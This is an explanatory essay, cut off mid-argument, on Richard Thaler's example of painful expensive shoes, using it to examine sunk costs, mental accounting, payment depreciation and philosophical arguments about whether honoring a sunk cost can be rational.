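# Thaler's painful expensive shoes: sunk costs and mental accounting

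## The painful shoes and the case for ignoring their price

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. In standard economic theory, sunk costs should not affect decisions, because no present choice can change them. People often take them into account anyway. Richard Thaler, an American economist, is a founder of behavioral economics, which uses psychology to explain what people actually choose. He has collected examples of this behavior since he was a graduate student, including one about a pair of shoes.

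In his 1999 article "Mental Accounting Matters", Thaler describes someone who buys a pair of shoes that fit well in the shop but hurt badly the first day they are worn. The buyer tries them again a few days later, and they hurt even more. Thaler predicts that the more the buyer paid, the more times he or she will try to wear them. The buyer will eventually stop wearing the shoes but leave them in the closet, and the more they cost, the longer they will stay there. In the end the buyer will throw them away, whatever they cost.

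Thaler writes that one of these predicted behaviors, repeatedly trying to wear expensive shoes, may be rational, especially if the buyer would have to replace them. But he says that keeping expensive shoes in the closet longer cannot be rational unless they take up less space than cheap ones.

A buyer can take the price of replacing the shoes into account without giving any weight to the price already paid. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that another day's wear will soften the leather for good. Trying again is then worth $30 on average to a buyer who would otherwise spend $300 on a new pair, but only $3 to one who would otherwise spend $30. If a day of sore feet is about as bad as losing $20, the attempt is worth making only with the expensive pair. The $300 is the price of the next pair, which the buyer has not yet bought. Someone who got the same shoes as a gift, and would want to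 replace them, has the same reason to keep trying.

The joke about closet space rests on an argument that unworn shoes only take up room, and take up the same room whatever they cost. The resale value of expensive shoes is a reason to sell them soon, before they go out of style, and hardly a reason to keep them for three years. A better reason to keep them is that the owner may still hope to wear them one day, and a well-made pair is worth a longer wait than a poor one. Thaler's "cannot" is probably a little too strong for that case. Still, the quality of the shoes justifies that wait, and quality tends to go with price. To find out whether the price itself gives anyone a reason, one has to keep the shoes the same and change only what the buyer paid.

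### Where the example comes from

The passage about the shoes comes from an article published nineteen years after Thaler's first paper on the subject, though writers often credit it to that first paper. *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice* (Thaler, 1980) named the sunk-cost effect and illustrated it with two other stories. In one, a family pays $40 for tickets to a basketball game 60 miles from home. There is a snowstorm on the day of the game, but they go anyway, remarking that they would have stayed home if the tickets had been free. In the other, a man pays $300 for a year's membership of a tennis club and develops tennis elbow after two weeks. He keeps playing in pain because he does not want to waste the money.

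The basketball story is based on a real event with the opposite outcome. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, Thaler recalls that he and a friend named Jeffrey had two free tickets to a professional game in Buffalo, normally a 75-minute drive from Rochester, where he was studying. A snowstorm came and they stayed at home. Jeffrey, who was not an economist, observed that they would have gone if they had paid full price. Thaler thought Jeffrey was right about how people behave, but could not reconcile this with the theory he was learning, because losing more money on a game should not make it more attractive.

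By his own account, Thaler had at that stage "a collection of anecdotes without a hint of data", and it took him some time to see how such anecdotes might be useful. He explains in the lecture that many economists would readily grant that people make mistakes, because random mistakes cancel out on average and leave the theory's predictions more or less intact. Mistakes that lean in one direction do not cancel out, and the shoes example describes mistakes of this kind: the more the shoes cost, the more often buyers wear them and the longer they store them. If buyers gave up on their shoes too early about as often as too late, regardless of price, the example would not challenge the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), which awarded him that year's prize in economics, traces his whole program of bringing psychology into the discipline to the 1980 article.

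Of the two older stories, the tennis elbow is closer to the shoes, since in both a person puts up with physical pain to get some use out of a purchase. But a basketball ticket is worthless by midnight and a membership lapses at the end of the year, so in those cases the expiry date determines when the payment stops mattering. Shoes can sit in a closet for as long as the owner likes, which lets Thaler ask how long a past payment continues to affect someone. He predicts that the effect fades, though the passage reports no data on anybody's shoes.

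### What counts as honoring a sunk cost

A cost is sunk only to the extent that the buyer can no longer recover it. If the shop will take the shoes back for a full refund, none of the $300 is sunk, and wearing them outside may forfeit the refund. If the shop refuses but a neighbor with narrower feet offers $100, then $200 is sunk, and the buyer gives up the other $100 by keeping the shoes. An introductory economics textbook from Macmillan gives the example of a student who paid a $200 registration fee for a collectors' convention and then, as the weekend approaches, finds that going would take up the last of the time left to study for midterm exams. The whole fee is sunk because the organizers will not refund it and the student cannot transfer it to anyone else.

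The *sunk-cost effect* is the tendency to use or continue something more because one has paid for it. One can accept this claim about behavior without thinking anybody foolish. The *sunk-cost fallacy* is the same tendency judged to be an error of reasoning. Writers easily switch between the two terms. Thaler's 1980 paper uses "effect", but when he retells the story of the free tickets in an interview for the Nobel Prize's *Richard H. Thaler* podcast, he introduces it as what economists call the fallacy. The Macmillan textbook defines the fallacy as deciding by how much one has already spent instead of by how the decision might affect one's present well-being, which more or less assumes that these two ways of deciding must differ.

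Whether they do diverge is in dispute, so it helps to have a term that doesn't assume an answer. People *honor a sunk cost* when they choose an option because of what they spent on it, and would have chosen differently if they had spent nothing. A woman who wears her $300 shoes because she likes how they look, and would wear them just as often if they had been a present, is not honoring a sunk cost. Jeffrey's remark about the tickets fits the definition, since they stay in when the tickets are free but would go if they had paid.

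Thaler's lecture makes a related distinction between normative theories, which describe what a rational person would choose, and descriptive theories, which predict what people will choose. He thinks the basic flaw of the economics he was taught was that it used one theory for both. His three predictions about the shoes are descriptive, and the remarks he attaches to them are normative. He thinks people will keep expensive shoes longer but have no good reason to. He explains this behavior by how people keep accounts in their heads, which is a separate matter from whether they should behave that way.

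### Same shoes, different prices

The case for ignoring the price is strongest when only the price varies. Suppose Anna and Ben own the same shoes in the same size, and the shoes hurt their feet in the same places. Each has worn the pair twice, and they have the same other shoes and the same closet space. Neither can return or sell the shoes. Anna bought hers in a clearance sale for $30, and Ben paid the full $300.

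Suppose that by now neither has any hope of the leather softening, and that another day in the shoes would be as bad for either of them as losing $20. If Anna throws the shoes away, she is down $30 in all. If she wears them once more first, she is down the equivalent of $50. Ben is down $300 if he throws his away and the equivalent of $320 if he wears them once more first. Wearing the shoes again leaves each of them the equivalent of $20 worse off. More generally, if *w* is the value of what follows from wearing the shoes, *d* the value of what follows from discarding them, and *p* the price, the choice is between *w* − *p* and *d* − *p*. Since *p* is subtracted from both, it doesn't affect which is larger.

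So any reason to wear the shoes applies to both Anna and Ben or to neither. If the shoes go well with a suit or cause blisters, they do so for both of them. Anna and Ben face the same possible outcomes from here, and differ only in that Ben has already spent money he won't get back whether or not he wears the shoes.

Ben may naturally protest, much as the man with the tennis elbow does, that he would be wasting $300 by throwing the shoes out. But wearing them would not get any of the money back. He can now waste only whatever use the shoes have left. Anna's shoes have exactly as much use left, so if she would waste nothing worth having by throwing hers out, it is hard to see how Ben would.

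The price can matter indirectly. Other things equal, it leaves Ben $270 poorer than Anna, and poorer people have reason to put up with more discomfort before buying new shoes. But that reason depends on how much money Ben has now. He would have the same reason if he had paid $30 for the shoes and lost $270 from his wallet on the way home. If Ben had started out $270 richer than Anna, their present wealth would be equal, and the price he paid would give him no reason to choose differently from her.

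### Separability

The comparison rests on the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which decision theorists call separability. One should choose as if the situation had just begun, however one arrived in it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, quotes a blog commenter who turned this into an everyday rule of occasionally pretending to have just been teleported into one's present life and deciding from there. Under this rule, Ben would judge the shoes as a painful pair he had just found, regardless of what he paid for them.

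Under separability, someone who looks only forward still takes the past into account when it provides evidence about the future or affects what lies ahead. Ben's two painful days are his best evidence about the third day. Past spending can also change the choice he or anyone else faces, as when half of a bridge is already built and only the other half remains to be paid for.

Biologists once faced the same confusion. As Gwern recounts, Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favor the offspring in which they have already invested more, so they would favor the older of two young. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied in 1976 that the older one is the better prospect because it needs less further care. Since the older chick has usually received more care and also needs less, observing which chick a parent feeds can't show which explanation is right. To separate the two factors, Maestripieri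 and Alleva confronted nursing mice with a male intruder on the eighth day in a 1991 experiment. Some mothers had raised four pups from the start, while others had raised eight until the experimenters removed four a few hours before the test. The second group had invested far more but had the same number of pups left to protect, which is how Ben compares with Anna. The two groups were equally aggressive toward the intruder, while mothers who still had eight pups fought harder. The experiment doesn't show what people ought to do, but a fair test of whether the price matters must likewise vary past investment while keeping what is still at stake the same.

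Suppose an agent can choose an option that returns $10 or one that returns $6, and has chosen the $6 option in earlier rounds. It does $4 better by switching. Gwern accepts this reasoning as valid but doubts that its premises often hold outside the example, which leaves out risk, consequences that arrive much later, and the ways earlier investment changes the options now available. These are fair complaints about careless uses of the argument, but they are not yet objections to separability, because risks, delayed consequences and changed options all lie in the future, and a better description of the future would include them.

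A harder doubt concerns an unstated assumption in the comparison of Anna and Ben, that the past doesn't affect the value of the outcomes ahead. Sometimes it clearly does. Two people might spend otherwise identical evenings at home, but if one of them promised last week to help a friend move that evening, that person is also breaking a promise. Few would tell that person to ignore the promise because it was made last week. If throwing out $300 shoes were likewise bad for Ben in a way that it isn't for Anna, their outcomes would differ and the argument would fail.

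A defender of separability cannot allow every such description. If "discarding shoes that cost $300" and "discarding shoes that cost $30" count as different outcomes merely because the words differ, no choice could ever violate the principle. But excluding all such descriptions would mean that promises no longer count as reasons either. So anyone who thinks Ben has a reason to put the shoes back on, and Anna doesn't, has to say what he would gain or preserve by doing so that she would not.

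## How mental accounting explains wearing them anyway

Thaler uses prospect theory to explain why Ben might wear his shoes again when Anna would not. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory, which describes how people choose under risk, in 1979. It includes a *value function*, a curve showing how good or bad gains and losses feel. In his 1980 paper, Thaler derived the sunk-cost effect from the shape of this curve. In the 1999 article that contains the shoe example, he puts more weight on the moment when people admit to themselves that they have lost money. The two explanations lead to different predictions for shoes that bring no pleasure at all.

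### The value function

The value function has three features. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, usually what they have now, rather than by their total wealth. They show *diminishing sensitivity*, so the difference between losing $10 and losing $20 feels bigger than the difference between losing $1,010 and losing $1,020, and the same is true of gains. They are *loss averse*, so the pain of losing $10 is greater than the pleasure of gaining $10.

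People show diminishing sensitivity in ordinary shopping. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for a total of $140, when another branch of the store, a 20-minute drive away, had the calculator for $5 less. When the calculator cost $15 and the jacket $125, 68 percent said they would make the drive, but only 29 percent said so when the prices were swapped. Since the saving and the total bill were the same in both versions, people apparently compared the $5 with the price of the calculator alone. Kahneman and Tversky call this a topical account, a mental account that covers only the matter at hand.

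In one study, people imagined holding one of two jobs, which differed in salary and workplace temperature. Most wanted to keep whichever job they had started with. They showed loss aversion, giving more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain.

### The 1980 derivation

Thaler's derivation starts with a free item whose pleasure balances the trouble of using it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, restate it for a $12 football ticket and a blizzard, and the same reasoning applies to shoes. Let *L*(*x*) be how bad a loss of *x* feels, and let *c* be the amount of money that would feel as bad to lose as a day of discomfort in the shoes. Since the pleasure of wearing them balances the discomfort, it is worth *L*(*c*), and someone who got the shoes free doesn't care whether they wear them.

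Someone who paid *p* for the shoes feels −*L*(*p*) if they don't wear them. If they do, they get the pleasure *L*(*c*) but feel the price and the discomfort together as one loss, −*L*(*c* + *p*). So wearing the shoes is better whenever *L*(*c* + *p*) is smaller than *L*(*c*) + *L*(*p*). Given diminishing sensitivity, this holds for any price above zero, because sore feet feel less bad when added to an existing loss than they do alone.

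Suppose that a loss of *x* feels like −2√*x* and that wearing the shoes causes a discomfort of 9. Taken alone, the discomfort feels like −2√9, or −6, so a pleasure of 6 from wearing the shoes would exactly balance it. If the shoes cost $16 and the price is added to the discomfort, wearing them gives 6 − 2√25, or −4. Leaving them off gives −2√16, or −8.

| Price paid | Wearing | Not wearing | Advantage of wearing |
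|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $16 | −4 | −8 | 4 |
| $40 | −8 | −12.65 | 4.65 |

The advantage grows slowly with the price. For Ben's $300 it would be about 5.5, and it can never exceed 6, the whole of the pleasure. The advantage comes from the curve. If losses felt bad in exact proportion to their size, the price would cancel out, as it did when Anna and Ben compared what they had to gain. Loss aversion is the 2 in the formula, and any other multiplier would give the same ranking as long as the pleasure still balanced the discomfort.

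The price can also lead someone to wear shoes they would leave off if they had got them free. If the pleasure is only 2, someone with free shoes doesn't wear them, since wearing them gives −4. At $16, wearing them and leaving them off both give −8. At $40, wearing them gives −12, slightly better than the −12.65 from leaving them off, so the person wears them.

If the shoes give no pleasure, no price is high enough to make wearing them the better choice. Wearing the $16 pair gives −10, against −8 for not wearing it, and wearing the $40 pair gives −14, against −12.65. A higher price narrows the gap but never closes it, because discomfort always adds to the total loss. The derivation therefore applies only to a buyer who still likes something about the shoes, such as how they look. It also doesn't easily explain why anyone stops wearing them. If the buyer adds yesterday's pain to the price as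 part of the loss, today's pain feels even smaller, and the buyer should keep wearing the shoes until the pleasure wears off or the pain gets worse.

### Opening and closing an account

In the 1999 article, Thaler treats the purchase as a mental account that opens when the buyer pays for the shoes, with the price as a debit. If the buyer gets enough good wear out of them, the account closes in balance. If the buyer gives up on them first, it closes at a loss, and the buyer feels that loss. Continuing to wear the shoes delays this.

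Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed a similar explanation for why the man with tennis elbow keeps playing. They argue that consumers don't normally feel a payment as a loss, because they get something for it. As long as the man plays, he can think of his fee as the cost of playing tennis. If he stops, he has to recognize it as a "dead loss", which may be worse than the pain in his arm.

Kahneman and Tversky had some evidence that the same sum is easier to bear as a cost than as a loss. They asked 132 undergraduates whether they would accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $95 and a 90 percent chance of losing $5, and whether they would pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $100. The two offers are identical, because a lottery winner is also $95 better off after paying for the ticket. Yet 55 of the students answered the two questions differently,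 and 42 of those said they would turn down the gamble but buy the ticket.

With the same curve as before, this explanation allows for people to use a purchase that gives them no pleasure. Suppose someone must either endure a day's discomfort, which feels like −6, or close the account. Closing the account on a $16 purchase feels like −8, so enduring the discomfort is better. Closing it on a $4 purchase feels like only −4, so the person gives up.

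The tennis player does face a choice like that, because his membership runs down whether or not he plays. But Ben can put his shoes in a closet, which keeps the account open without hurting his feet. Once he loses hope that the leather will soften, storing them is better than wearing them or throwing them away. Until then, wearing them has one advantage over storing them, because only good use can close the account without a loss. That gives the order in Thaler's story, in which the buyer first wears the shoes, then stores them and finally throws them out.

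### Where the discomfort goes

Both explanations depend on which losses people put in the same account as the price. Kahneman and Tversky asked 200 people to imagine arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket. Only 46 percent would buy another. Of 183 people who imagined losing a $10 bill instead, 88 percent would still buy a ticket. They argued that a second ticket raises the cost of seeing the play to $20, which many people find too much, while people don't count the lost bill as part of that cost.

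The 1980 derivation works only if the buyer counts the pain of sore feet in the same account as the price. If the buyer feels the pain separately, wearing the $16 shoes gives 6 − 6 − 8, or −8, the same as leaving them off, so the price doesn't affect whether the buyer wears them. The 1999 explanation works better if the pain stays out of the account, because otherwise every painful day would add to the final loss and give the buyer a reason to close the account early.

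A 1995 paper by the psychologist Chip Heath on investments of time and money gives some indirect evidence that discomfort may stay out of the mental account. Heath found that people trying to rescue an investment of money were more willing to spend time than more money, and the reverse for an investment of time. He thinks people set a mental budget for a project and stop when they reach it, but have trouble counting a different kind of resource against that budget. Ben might refuse to pay a cobbler $20 to stretch shoes that have already cost him $300, yet put up with another day of pain as bad as losing $20. Because Heath studied time rather than pain, his finding supports the 1999 explanation only by analogy, but pain seems if anything harder to value in dollars.

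Mental accounting would explain too much if it let people assign the discomfort to whichever account fit the result. Brendl, Markman and Higgins (1998), in *Mental Accounting as Self-Regulation*, argue that it is unclear how people decide which items belong together. They propose that people set up an account for a goal they are pursuing and weight each gain or loss by how typical it is of that goal. If so, blisters should count heavily against walking shoes but lightly against shoes bought to look good at a wedding, and people should put up with the pain longer in the wedding shoes.

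On either explanation, holding on to the shoes spares Ben the feeling of losing $300 and spares Anna the feeling of losing only $30. Kahneman and Tversky are cautious about whether such feelings count as reasons. They write that paying twice for a ticket may be more annoying than losing $10 in cash, and that if annoyance is a legitimate consideration, one cannot readily call the answers to the theater questions a mistake. But they found that people who had first considered the lost $10 bill were more willing to replace the lost ticket. The annoyance seems to have been weaker once people saw that they could think of the ticket as lost cash.

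### Book value and the closet

The open account for a pair of shoes shrinks as the owner enjoys wearing them. Okada (2001), in *Trade-ins, Mental Accounting, and Product Replacement Decisions*, calls the remaining balance the *mental book value*, which is the price paid minus the value of the enjoyment the owner has had so far. If a comfortable $300 pair gives $5 worth of enjoyment each time, its book value is zero after 60 wearings, and the owner can discard the shoes feeling that they got their money's worth. Ben has worn his shoes twice without enjoying them, so their book value is still $300. A bad purchase is therefore harder to write off than a good one, even though its owner has less to lose by getting rid of it.

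Okada tested this idea on people deciding whether to replace a product. In her model the appeal of an upgrade is

*u*(*E*₁ − *E*₀ − *P*₁) − *w*(*BV*₀),

where *E*₁ and *E*₀ are the enjoyment the owner expects from the new and old products, *P*₁ is the price of the new one and *BV*₀ is the book value of the old one. The function *w* is steeper than *u*, because people mind a write-off more than they mind paying the same amount for something new. It follows that a shop should sell more by offering $80 for the old product than by taking $80 off the new one.

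That is what happened when Okada asked undergraduates to imagine that they owned a basic camera and could buy a better one. Of those offered the $200 camera for $120, 44 percent would buy it. Of those offered $80 for their old camera as a trade-in, 56 percent would, even though they would pay the same $120 and lose the old camera. The trade-in mattered most for people with bad experiences of the old camera, 69 percent of whom would upgrade with a trade-in and 41 percent with a discount. Among those with good experiences, 44 percent would upgrade with a trade-in and 46 percent with a discount.

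To check whether people simply like trade-ins, Okada told another group that they had won the old camera in a free lottery. The difference disappeared, as 60 percent bought when offered a trade-in and 59 percent when offered a discount. The cameras were imaginary, but the lottery version is a fair test of sunk costs because it removes the payment and leaves the camera unchanged.

Enjoyment alone cannot explain why the shoes leave the closet, because nobody enjoys shoes in a closet. By Okada's simple subtraction, the book value of Ben's pair would stay at $300 forever. The book value must also fall with time, and there is evidence that it does. Heath and Fennema (1996) found that people write down durable goods in roughly equal steps over time. In *Payment Depreciation*, Gourville and Soman (1998) found across a range of purchases that people gradually adapt to a past payment, so it has less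 and less influence on whether they use what they bought. They call this adaptation *payment depreciation*.

Payment depreciation can produce both of Thaler's predictions about the closet. Suppose that the psychological weight of a payment falls by 30 percent every year, and that owners throw shoes out once writing them off feels no worse than losing $20. Anna's $30 pair feels like a $21 loss after one year and a loss of less than $15 after two, so she throws it out in the second year. Ben's $300 pair still feels like a loss of about $25 after seven years, so he keeps it until the eighth. Both owners eventually throw their shoes away, but Ben keeps his much longer. The rate and the threshold are invented, but the more expensive pair would be kept longer if both payments faded at any same steady rate.

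*A Model of Mental Accounting and Reference Price Adaptation*, a later paper in *Management Science*, explains both the sunk-cost effect and payment depreciation with a single mechanism. In the model, a consumer keeps an unused item in a mental account at a reference price, its book value, and compares the benefit of using the item with that price when it leaves the account. The reference price adapts over time, so removing the same item can mean a large loss early on and a small one later.

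In one version of mental accounting, past payments would fade almost at once. Prelec and Loewenstein (1997), in *Beyond Time Discounting*, argue that future payments spoil people's pleasure more than past ones. Someone who rents a tuxedo mentally charges the fee to that evening's party, so writing the check is especially painful if the party is boring, whereas someone who bought a tuxedo years ago can wear it as if it were free. In another example, a person pays for a vacation in nine installments, three of which are due after the trip. Near the end, the pleasure left in the vacation no longer outweighs those three payments, and thinking about them spoils the last few days.

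This would explain why many people like to pay for vacations in advance. In a survey reported in lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, 63 percent preferred to pay for a $1,200 Caribbean vacation in six monthly installments of $200 before the trip rather than after it. For a washer-dryer on the same terms, only 24 percent wanted to pay first. Prelec and Loewenstein point out that a durable good remains useful while its owner pays for it, so the remaining payments need not exceed the value of the remaining use. Painful shoes are durable but have little use left, so if Ben had bought them on credit, the installments he still owed would exceed that value.

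But Ben has paid in full. The pair's longer treatment, *The Red and the Black* (1998), assumes that people can enjoy what they have already paid for as if it were free. Taken strictly, this means that the $300 he spent should no longer affect him and that the sunk-cost effect should not occur. Their model best fitted the survey answers of 60 percent of subjects, while a standard discounting model best fitted those of 29 percent, but the surveys asked how people like to time their payments, not whether they keep using things that hurt. Payment depreciation suggests a compromise, in which a purchase comes to feel free only gradually.

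### A rule against waste

A simpler explanation is that people dislike waste and apply a rule against it even when nothing can be saved. Arkes and Blumer think prospect theory describes the sunk-cost effect well but does not specify why people are so averse to sure losses. They argue that stopping means admitting one has wasted money, and people would rather not appear wasteful.

They tested this with a story about a host who has heated two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. The guest has canceled, and the host can eat only one dinner and must throw out the other. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only two the $3 dinner. In another story, a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's press, which is 50 percent faster than its own, for $10,000. When the company had just spent $200,000 on trucks, 49 of 64 students would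 buy the press. When it had just spent the $200,000 on a new press of its own, only 43 of 81 would, and those who refused wrote things like "I already have a good, new press that costs a lot of money."

Both results fit mental accounting as well as they fit a rule against waste. Discarding the $5 dinner closes an account at a bigger loss than discarding the $3 one, and replacing a week-old press means writing off nearly all of its book value. Whether the two explanations differ much depends on what people think they are wasting. If it is the object, Okada's camera result is a problem for the rule. A working camera is just as useful if its owner won it, so trading it in should be just as appealing as a way to avoid waste, but the trade-in had no extra appeal when the camera had been free. If it is the money, the rule comes close to Thaler's explanation, and Okada combines the two by citing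 waste aversion as one reason write-offs hurt so much.

The two explanations still differ on why Ben keeps the shoes in his closet. Shoes that nobody will wear again are wasted whether they sit on a shelf or go in the trash, so a rule against waste gives him no reason to keep them, unless he minds admitting the waste. Nor does the rule by itself explain why he could throw them out in eight years but not today. Payment depreciation explains this, because it means the $300 bothers him less as time passes.

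## Arguments that honoring a sunk cost can be rational

Mental accounting may explain why Ben keeps wearing painful shoes after Anna has given up on the same pair, but it does not show that he has a good reason to. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such reasons. In some of their arguments, Ben can only use the price as evidence about the future, while in others, having paid it makes one of his present options better or worse.

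### What the price can tell the buyer

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational to let sunk costs affect one's behavior in a broad range of situations. Their reasons are that past costs carry information, people care about their reputations, and money and time are limited.

A past cost can be evidence of the buyer's earlier judgment. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor whose project needs two rounds of investment. By the second round the investor may have forgotten what the project originally seemed worth, and the amount already invested is a clue. Suppose Ben comes across his shoes after five years and remembers that he paid $300 but not why he liked them. He can infer that he once thought they were worth at least that much. Anna, who paid $30, can infer only that she thought hers were worth at least that, so Ben has a better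 reason to try his on again.

In that case the price matters even though the shoes are identical, but only because Ben has forgotten something. If he found a note describing what he had liked about the shoes, he would learn little more from the price. If Anna remembered that she would gladly have paid $300, she would have the same reason he does. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends taking past costs seriously because people may have thought more carefully or had better evidence when they made the earlier decision. With painful shoes, people usually have better evidence now. Ben had a few minutes in the shop to judge the fit, and he has had two full days since.

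The price may also be evidence about the leather. Suppose one more day's wear will soften 30 percent of pairs that normally sell for $300 but only 10 percent of pairs that normally sell for $30, and that a softened pair is worth $100 to its owner. Another day in the expensive kind is then worth $30 on average, more than the $20 worth of discomfort, while a day in the cheap kind is worth only $10. But Anna's shoes also normally sell for $300, so she should give them another day too, even though she paid only $30.

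Contrary to Thaler's claim, resale value can justify keeping expensive shoes longer. It is usually a reason to sell soon, but selling takes effort. If finding a buyer is as much trouble as losing $15, shoes that would fetch $100 are worth keeping until the owner has a free afternoon, and shoes that would fetch $5 may as well be thrown out today. A pair that collectors want might be worth storing for years. These reasons depend on what the shoes would sell for now, so they apply equally to someone who got the shoes as a present.

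### Binding a later self

In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the American philosopher Nozick (1991) defends the tendency to honor sunk costs as a way to resist temptation. He imagines wanting to attend many concerts this year but knowing that he will often prefer to stay home when the evening comes. He buys tickets in advance, even though the box office will still have some on the night, because he knows he won't want to waste the money. He wants to go beforehand and is glad afterward that he went, so his preference changes only on the evening itself. Paying for a year at the gym can work the same way.

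The tendency to honor sunk costs could help Ben if his shoes were going to soften. Suppose that after ten painful days, each as bad as losing $20, he would have a pair worth $400 to him. He should keep wearing them, but if he gives too much weight to today's comfort, he will put on his old shoes every morning. Thinking about the $300 he spent might stop him. If the shoes will never soften, the same thought only leads him to keep hurting his feet.

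Nozick asks whether people should take a pill that would stop them from ever honoring sunk costs again. He thinks that might be unwise, depending on how often the tendency helps them, how often it harms them, and how much is at stake each time. Suppose the tendency gets Ben to ten concerts a year, each worth $30 more to him than a night at home, and makes him wear hopeless shoes on five days, each as bad for him as losing $20. He gains $300 and loses $100, so he should refuse the pill. The tendency is worth having even though wearing the shoes is a mistake, and he would do better still if he went to the concerts and left the shoes at home.

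Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, describes this gap as one about reasons for desires. A concert may be worth hearing, which is a reason to want to hear it. Wanting to use their tickets may get people out of the house, but that is a benefit of having the desire and doesn't show that using the tickets is worth wanting. Doody reports that David Steele, in a 1996 reply to Nozick, criticized Nozick's argument largely for relying on such benefits. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that no benefit of having an irrational desire could make the desire rational. If he is right, Ben may be glad that he hates waste and still have no reason to put the shoes on.

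Nozick thinks the tendency to honor sunk costs can also help people who do not have weak wills. If others know that someone will stick to a project whatever happens, they have less reason to make threats, even if everyone involved is otherwise rational. But this is again a benefit of having the tendency, and it seems unlikely that anyone would threaten Ben over his shoes.

Ben might answer that if he gives up on the shoes today, he will find it harder to make himself use his concert tickets next month. Nozick makes a similar point about principles such as never eating between meals. People who break one come to expect that they will break it again, and may get discouraged and stop trying. If Ben's habit works like this, he has a reason to wear the shoes today, perhaps a stronger one than Anna's, because abandoning a $300 purchase is a bigger lapse. But this reason depends on a prediction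 about his later behavior that is probably false. Nozick accepts that people can limit the damage by drawing a distinction they will keep respecting, and a rule of using whatever one has paid for unless it causes blisters seems easy enough to keep.

A more recent argument starts from the fact that people can't always rank their options. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) analyzes decisions by people with *incomplete preferences*, who for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor find them equally good. According to *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article from IESE Business School, where Müller-Trede teaches, such people have good reason to stick with what they chose before, since it keeps their choices consistent and gives them stability.

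Suppose Ben can't say whether smart shoes that pinch are better or worse than plain comfortable ones. He might trade the smart pair for the plain one, and later trade the plain one for a scuffed copy of the smart pair. Neither trade looks wrong to him, but he ends up with a worse version of what he started with. He would avoid this by sticking with his first choice. But Anna also chose her shoes, so she has the same reason to stick with them, whatever she paid. And once the pain leads either of them to decide which pair is better, their preferences about the shoes are no longer incomplete, so the argument no longer applies.

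### Giving past efforts a point

Thomas Kelly makes a bolder claim in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which other people have made significant sacrifices for a valuable goal and one prefers that their sacrifices not be in vain. Finishing the work can't undo the sacrifices, but it can make it true that those people helped bring about a success.

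Later events often affect what is true of earlier ones without causing any change in them. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto, in which even a chronicler who knew everything happening in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years' War was beginning.

Kauppinen thinks people's later choices can make their pasts better for them. He imagines Jerry, a lawyer who once nearly ruined his life with drink and drugs and now has job offers from two charities. One helps immigrants and the other helps inner-city youth, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. Jerry would do equally well in both jobs, be equally happy and do as much good. Kauppinen holds that Jerry still has some reason to choose the youth charity, because his worst years would then have taught him something useful. To rule out the possibility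 that the reason is just that Jerry would feel better about his past, Kauppinen supposes that both offers come with a pill that makes him forget his past.

In Kauppinen's view, many past investments are not really sunk. He counts a person's investment as sunk only if nothing they do now or later can make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. He argues that people benefit when their efforts contribute to their aims, and that the more they have put into an aim, the more they stand to gain if it succeeds and lose if it fails.

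But Kauppinen does not extend this to ordinary purchases. If someone has bought a $120 ticket to see one band, and a friend then offers a free ticket to see a better band on the same night, he thinks the rational choice is to see the better band. Buying a ticket takes so little effort that it hardly counts as pursuing an aim, and using the ticket would do almost nothing to make the purchase a better one.

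Ben tried on a pair of shoes and paid for them, which is much more like buying a ticket than like recovering from addiction. He presumably bought them to look smart and be able to walk, and wearing them would not achieve that.

Kelly's idea has more force if somebody made a real sacrifice. Suppose Ben's grandmother saved for a year to buy him the $300 shoes for his graduation. Wearing them to the ceremony, even if they gave him blisters, would fulfill the purpose of her saving, and he would have less reason to do it if she had bought them for $30. Here the past does seem to give him a reason to wear painful shoes. But that reason comes from her sacrifice, and the price would hardly matter if she could easily afford $300.

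Even if no grandmother is involved, Ben can still make his mistake serve a purpose. Kauppinen argues that people can redeem their past by finding a new use for it, even one they never intended. He mentions Monica Lewinsky, who has drawn on her own public shaming to speak for victims of online bullying. On a much smaller scale, Ben could redeem his purchase without wearing the shoes, by giving them to a friend with narrower feet or at least walking around the shop for longer next time.

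Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, looks for a better case for honoring sunk costs in things that people make over a long time and whose parts are worth more together than apart. The composer of a half-written symphony, for example, may have a reason to finish it that someone choosing a new project would lack. Like Kauppinen, Bass does not defend honoring the cost of an ordinary purchase. He describes a couple who have paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit at a resort but, on the drive there, feel out of sorts and would rather be at home. He does not argue that they should drive on.

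### Hiding a mistake

Doody's argument covers ordinary purchases. It begins with what he calls *diachronic misfortune*, which people suffer when their decisions over time lead to an outcome that is worse, by their own standards, than one they could have had by deciding differently earlier. Someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and then stays at home has suffered it, since they could have stayed at home and kept the $100. This doesn't mean they were irrational, because a sensible decision can turn out badly.

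Doody compares buying an opera ticket on purpose with getting one by accident. In the second case, you ask a ticket booth to break a $1,000 bill, and the absent-minded clerk hands you nine $100 bills and an opera ticket that looks like a tenth. On the night of the opera, you don't feel like going. You are down $100 for a ticket in both cases, but Doody would feel considerable pressure to go if he had bought the ticket on purpose and none if he had got it by accident, so the pressure can't come from the lost money alone.

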